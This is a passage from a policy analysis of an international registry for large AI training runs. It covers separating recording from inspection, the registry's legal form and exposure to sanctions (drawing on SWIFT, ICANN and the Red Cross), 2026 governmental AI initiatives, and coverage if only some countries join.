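| Expertise | It must recruit rare specialists as well as record-keepers | Large states have specialists, but small ones may not | It can pool specialists from many countries, but needs years to build a team |
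| Espionage risk | One body holds every company's plans and can see its code | Foreign officials see neither code nor data | Inspectors see some code, but only for the run in question |
| States' willingness | Joining means admitting inspectors from the start | Easy to accept at home, but other states may doubt the results | States can join the register first and accept inspection later |

If a registry had its own inspectors, the people who noticed a discrepancy could investigate it without persuading another office to act. The IAEA, for example, both receives states' accounts and checks them. The case of the Chinese swimmers showed that an accurate record is of little use if no one has a duty to follow it up.

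The shortage of experts is a strong reason to separate the tasks. The $8 million budget would pay for about 32 people, most of whom would work on filings, software and accounts. Technical inspections need specialists in computer security. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Governments and chip companies compete for the same people, so a small registry would struggle to hire even a few.

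Separation also limits the damage one spy could do. A dishonest employee of the registry could steal dates and quantities, which are valuable but won't help anyone build the model. A dishonest inspector might see code, but only from the run under investigation. An employee with access to both the register and the inspections could choose the most advanced project and arrange to inspect it.

States' willingness to join matters most, because those that refuse contribute no entries. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Hatz cites the explanation that it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a registry with the right to enter its data centres the same way, especially if American experts filled most of the posts. The United States would object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. Both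 could more easily accept a registry with no power to visit sites.

National authorities can't be the only inspectors, since their governments have an interest in the results. Brazil and Argentina solved a similar problem in 1991, after years of nuclear rivalry, by creating a joint agency called ABACC. It sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants, and the IAEA carries out its own checks alongside them. For AI, Baker and colleagues think states may find it easier to trust a neutral third party to act in good faith, but such a body would take longer to set up and wouldn't have the major powers' intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

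The better choice is to separate recording from inspection but give the registry a duty to refer problems. The registry could start with the chip counts and company records available now, without waiting for secure hardware or a treaty on inspections. If the national registrars couldn't explain a mismatch between a developer's figures and a cloud provider's within ten days, authorities in the data centre's host country would have 30 days to inspect it and report. Any participating government that still had doubts could then ask the separate inspection agency to examine that entry.

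The state concerned might refuse to admit the agency. The registry couldn't force it to, but it could publicly mark the entry "unverified". Governments and chip sellers could then decide what to do about the developer's next run.

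## Legal form and neutrality between rival states

A neutral registry treats rival states alike, whatever their conflicts. It would give American and Chinese developers the same number of days to explain a discrepancy, and it would keep accepting filings from both countries during a trade war. If a registry marked a Chinese entry "unverified", Chinese officials would want to know whose law its staff had to obey. They might suspect a registry set up as a California company of acting for the US government, and American officials would suspect one with its office in Shanghai of acting for the Chinese government.

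One way to test an operator's neutrality is to swap the names of the countries and ask whether it would have acted the same way. Equal treatment can still have unequal effects, since a rule on late filings hurts the participants that file late. An operator can also fail the test against its will, because a government can forbid it to deal with one of the participants. How easily a government can do this depends largely on the operator's legal form.

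### Three legal forms

States could create a registry by treaty, set up a private foundation under one country's law, or give a private body the protection of a treaty.

| | Treaty organisation | Private foundation | Private body backed by a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of creation | Years, and the treaty may never take effect | Weeks, once the founders agree | Months for the body, years for the treaty |
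| Immunity | Usually broad | Normally none | Whatever the treaty or the host state grants |
| Exposure to sanctions law | Low for the organisation, higher for its staff, banks and suppliers | High | Depends on whether the treaty or the host state exempts it |
| Who can leave | Any member, on the treaty's terms | Any government can stop requiring its companies to file | States can leave the treaty while the body carries on |
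| Who can block | States whose ratification the treaty requires, and later those with enough votes | The host state's courts and supervisor, and whoever appoints the board | The host state has less power, and the treaty's parties have more |

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force after 30 years, because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and two of them, the United States and China, signed but never ratified it. Its preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid making any one state's ratification indispensable, and could let a similar commission open the register before the treaty takes effect.

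The UN General Assembly can act faster because no government has a veto there. In December 1961 it passed a non-binding resolution asking states to report their space launches to the Secretary-General. Despite their hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union both began filing in the same register in 1962, about 13 years before the convention on registering space objects opened for signature.

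Setting up a private foundation takes only a deed, some money and an entry in the host state's commercial register, but agreement between governments takes much longer. More than two years passed between the G20's request for a legal entity identifier and the first board meeting of the Swiss foundation that runs the system. A foundation has no members, so a government can veto its decisions only if its statutes allow it. But a foundation must obey its host state's sanctions law. A foundation in Switzerland would have had to cut off sanctioned Russians in 2022, despite the country's reputation for neutrality, because the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions four days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

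The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, and a 1993 agreement with Switzerland gives it immunity from Swiss courts, with some exceptions. A registry could start as an ordinary foundation and acquire similar protection later. The World Anti-Doping Agency had existed for almost six years when states adopted the convention that supports its work.

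Immunity protects an organisation better than it protects the people and companies that the organisation relies on. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, a treaty body in The Hague, but in February 2025 it sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, who reportedly then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. A treaty-based registry would have the same weakness if it stored its entries with an American or Chinese cloud provider.

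### SWIFT and the banks it disconnected

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by the banks that use it. More than 11,000 financial institutions send each other payment instructions over its network, which carries messages but holds no money. Central banks from the G10 group of advanced economies, led by the National Bank of Belgium, oversee SWIFT's security and reliability but can't exempt it from sanctions.

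In March 2012 the EU banned financial messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. Members of the US Congress had been preparing penalties against SWIFT. Most of the banks rejoined SWIFT in 2016, after the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme took effect.

The second disconnection is more worrying for a registry's founders. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions that November. The EU did not follow, and had forbidden European companies to comply with the American measures. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the wider financial system. No Belgian or European law required the suspension, but SWIFT had American banks among its owners and a data centre in Virginia, so American penalties would have hurt it badly.

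After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to stop serving seven Russian banks from 12 March 2022, and added Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in June. SWIFT described itself as neutral and said that decisions on sanctions belonged to governments. It was legally required to comply, but it still treated Russian banks differently from German ones because of a conflict between their governments.

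Governments have also used SWIFT as a source of information. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded records of international payments from SWIFT's American data centre, and newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later built a centre in Switzerland so that it could store messages between European countries outside the United States. The EU and the US agreed terms for further access in 2010. A training-run registry would be just as exposed to the law of any country where it kept a readable copy of its confidential entries.

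### Why ICANN could refuse

On 28 February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of Russian websites and to shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, saying that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. ICANN also had no power over certificates, and independent organisations ran most of the root servers.

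ICANN passed the test of swapped names, since it would presumably have given Russia the same answer about Ukraine's domain. But its refusal to remove .ru doesn't show that it could have resisted its own host state. The request came from Ukraine, which had no authority over a California company, whereas SWIFT's order came from the legislature whose rules bound it. In April 2022 the US Treasury expressly authorised many internet services for Russia despite its sanctions, and the United States never ordered ICANN to remove .ru. If it had, ICANN would have had to obey the order or challenge it in court.

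The US government also had practical reasons not to order the removal of Russia's .ru domain. Sanctions officials prefer measures they can target. SWIFT, for example, can disconnect one bank and leave the rest of a country's payments running. Removing .ru would have broken millions of addresses at once, including those of hospitals and of journalists who opposed the war.

Victims of terrorism who had won damages from Iran tried to seize its domain, .ir, from ICANN. In 2016 a US federal appeals court refused, mainly because a seizure would have harmed people who had nothing to do with the case. The judges' caution, rather than any legal immunity, kept the domain in place.

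RIPE NCC, the Dutch association that registers internet addresses for Europe and the Middle East, also refused a request from Ukraine. But the Dutch government regards internet addresses as economic resources, which EU sanctions freeze. A sanctioned company keeps its addresses but can't transfer them or receive new ones. The same compromise would make a registry of training runs misleading, because a frozen entry would still describe a run as "planned" when the model was already in use.

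### Keeping sanctioned developers on the register

Suppose a Chinese developer files an opening entry in January 2027 and the United States puts the company on a sanctions list in April. The registry is a Swiss foundation that charges a fee of $200,000 for each run. An American bank in the payment chain blocks the fee, and the foundation's lawyers advise it to stop dealing with the company. When the run ends in May, nobody files a closing entry.

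Sanctions that kept a developer out of the registry would achieve nothing, because the developer would escape a duty and other governments would lose sight of its runs. A bank, by contrast, loses business when SWIFT disconnects it, so sanctions officials should be more willing to exempt a registry than a payment network. The founders could ask the host state, the United States and the EU to declare in advance that sanctions do not prohibit filing, correcting or paying for an entry. The operator could also waive a fee if a bank blocked the payment, since losing one fee would reduce its $8 million budget by only 2.5 per cent.

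An exemption would be harder to obtain if registration helped companies buy chips. The United States would be unlikely to let a registry issue numbers that gave companies access to chips its export controls were meant to deny them. A registry that only records facts has a better chance of remaining neutral, and would lose that advantage if it became part of chip controls.

A host state can repeal any exemption it grants by law, and the repeal would breach its obligations to other countries only if a treaty guaranteed the exemption. The founders could therefore keep an encrypted copy of the register in a second country, with statutes that allow the foundation to move its seat there. Russia opened a domestic alternative to SWIFT's messaging after sanctions over Crimea in 2014, and China launched its own system for cross-border payments in 2015. If China lost confidence in the registry, it could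 likewise keep its own, and there would no longer be a shared record.

### Where governments stand

Four initiatives in the second half of 2026 gathered signatures for some form of international institution or shared reporting, but none proposes a register of training runs.

| Initiative | Signed by | Who did not sign | What it would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 July | 29 countries, including China and Russia | No Western government is among the founders that Xinhua names | Nothing specified |
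| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain and France | Serious safety incidents |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | Yann LeCun, among others | Significant security incidents |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Findings from tests of models |

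The September call came from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, A News reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the request to member states, according to *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (WAM, 2026).

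An institution that acted on capability thresholds could use a training-run register as an early warning, because a large run usually comes before a large gain in capability. But the call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He would rather enforce existing European law and American laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right about the delay, but enforcing those laws would not reveal how many large training runs were under way.

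The October letter, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyber-attacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually be public, according to CNA. Developers would at first have to keep these systems disconnected from outside networks. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

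An incident registry starts a file only after something has gone wrong, by which time a training-run registry would already have one, opened before the model existed. The two would be more useful together, because if an incident report cited the run's registry number, such as 2027-014, investigators could see who had trained the model and which later runs had built on it.

#### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the November meeting in Paris, which about 50 people joined by video. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Within a day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian version lists ten companies and the Dutch version nine, because the Dutch version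 omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". That promise is relevant to a registry because most existing laws focus on models that companies release. But the declaration doesn't require anyone to report that training has started. It also doesn't set up a shared system for incidents, and commits the signatories only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

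The Dutch version and the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results. The Canadian version omits it. The difference may only be a late edit, but a government that wanted to base a verification system on this text would need to know which version the others had signed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the two leading AI powers.

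#### China's organisation

China has already taken the treaty route. Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders.

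In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the proposed design with 14 other AI agreements and institutions shortly before the signing. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored each text by adding the weight it gives to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting the weight it gives to rights and safety. The Chinese proposal scored +2.0, the EU's AI Act −2.0, and the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel zero. The proposal was also open to any sovereign state, whereas bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI expect members to share certain political values.

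The organisation admits any state, which is an advantage for a neutral registry. But Guey and colleagues gave it only one out of five for institutional machinery, which covers a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. The July agreement has since given it founding members and presumably a charter. The United States would still find it hard to accept the organisation as a registrar because its seat is in Shanghai.

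Chinese institutions have also argued for a framework centred on the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the World Internet Conference, makes this case and includes contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. It criticises countries that use export controls and "technological blockades" for strategic advantage, and blames zero-sum thinking for the shrinking space for cooperation. China therefore seems very unlikely to join a registry that enforces its rules by withholding chips.

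#### Washington and Beijing

The United States opposes a global regulator. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said his government would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). At the same summit, President Xi called for closer coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

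In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but they couldn't agree on what to call the subject. The White House text refers to "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The quoted passages are otherwise nearly identical, and neither mentions training runs.

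Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and establish a direct line for serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The details of that line were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Straits Times reported that another meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

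### Starting without everyone

Because these positions are so far apart, a registry would probably have to start with only some countries. It would then lack some runs even if every developer it covered complied. Suppose that of the 40 yearly runs in the earlier budget example, American developers carry out 29, Chinese developers 7, and developers in other, willing countries 4. These figures are invented, but a few companies in two countries do carry out most of the largest runs.

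| Who takes part | Runs recorded, out of 40 | Which runs it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Willing states, for their own developers only | 4 | Almost all the largest runs |
| Willing states, also covering their data centres and markets | 25 | Foreign runs for models that stay in-house or at home |
| The United States and China alone | 36 | Runs in all other countries |
| Linked national registers, with no federal duty in the United States | 11 | All the American runs |
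| Linked national registers, with a duty in every country | 40 | Undeclared runs, which every arrangement would miss |

#### Willing states

The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call might be willing to take part in a registry. They include Canada, Germany, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission, and five of the governments also signed in Paris. The signatories could set up a foundation in less than a year if they agreed on its statutes, but a registry of only their own developers would hardly justify the cost.

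These governments could cover more runs by using their control over data centres and markets. In the example, 3 of the 36 American and Chinese runs take place in data centres on their territory, and 18 others produce models for sale in their countries. If the governments demanded an entry for each, the register would hold 25 runs. The EU could build on its existing requirement for notice of models for its market above 10^25 FLOP.

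The 15 missing runs would include the ones that worry governments most, such as runs for models that a developer uses only in-house or that a defence ministry trains. The US government might also stop American companies from registering their runs. Until 11 October, according to CNA, the Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving even Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests. A registry entry with dates and quantities reveals much less than access to a model, but the US government could restrict those entries too.

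A registry of willing states would also have trouble being neutral from the start. Its founders would mostly be American allies, and they would write the counting rules and appoint the first directors before China had a seat. They could reserve seats for countries with frontier developers and commit to reviewing the rules when one of those countries joined. China may still prefer its own organisation. Kazakhstan signed both the September call and the Shanghai agreement, so a developer that rented a Kazakh data centre could have to register the same run with two rival bodies. A common format and a shared run number would at least prevent the two bodies from counting the run twice.

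#### The United States and China alone

Two governments can agree faster than 20, and in this example they would cover nine-tenths of the runs. They also wouldn't need an operator. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Each sent its notices through a communications centre in its own capital. The United States and China could announce large training runs in much the same way over their planned incident channel.

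Such an exchange would be easier to reconcile with Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation", because no third party would have authority over American companies. But those companies have had no general federal duty to report training runs since Executive Order 14110 was revoked. For the US government to have the information to share, Congress or a new executive order would have to require reporting, or the companies would have to report voluntarily.

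If two rival governments exchanged notices of training runs, each would have to trust the other's notices, because neither could confirm a run by satellite and radar, as the Americans and Soviets confirmed missile launches. Other countries would have no right to see the notices, although they would share the risks. The exchange could also stop whenever relations deteriorated. A private foundation with its own copy of the records could at least preserve what the two governments had already filed.

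#### Linked national registers

Under the third approach, each country keeps its own register in a common format and sends agreed fields to the others. Governments could first set up registers under their own laws and connect them later. No foreign body would receive a company's filing directly, which should make this approach the easiest for both the United States and China to accept.

The links themselves are a burden. If every register exchanged data with every other under a separate agreement, n registers would need

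n(n − 1) / 2

agreements. Twelve countries would need 66, while a central operator would need only one with each country. Direct links have a political advantage, though, because two countries that distrust each other can leave out their own link and still exchange data with everyone else. A run that crossed their borders might then appear twice or not at all, unless a third country compared the entries.

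Linked registers can hold only what is collected under national law, which in most countries is very little. In the example, without a federal duty in the United States, they would hold 11 of the 40 runs, and even that would require China to change its rules. New York could start to fill the gap if its AI office required notice of each large run. But the US Constitution restricts states' agreements with foreign governments, so New York's safest contribution would be to publish run numbers in the common format and let other registers copy them.
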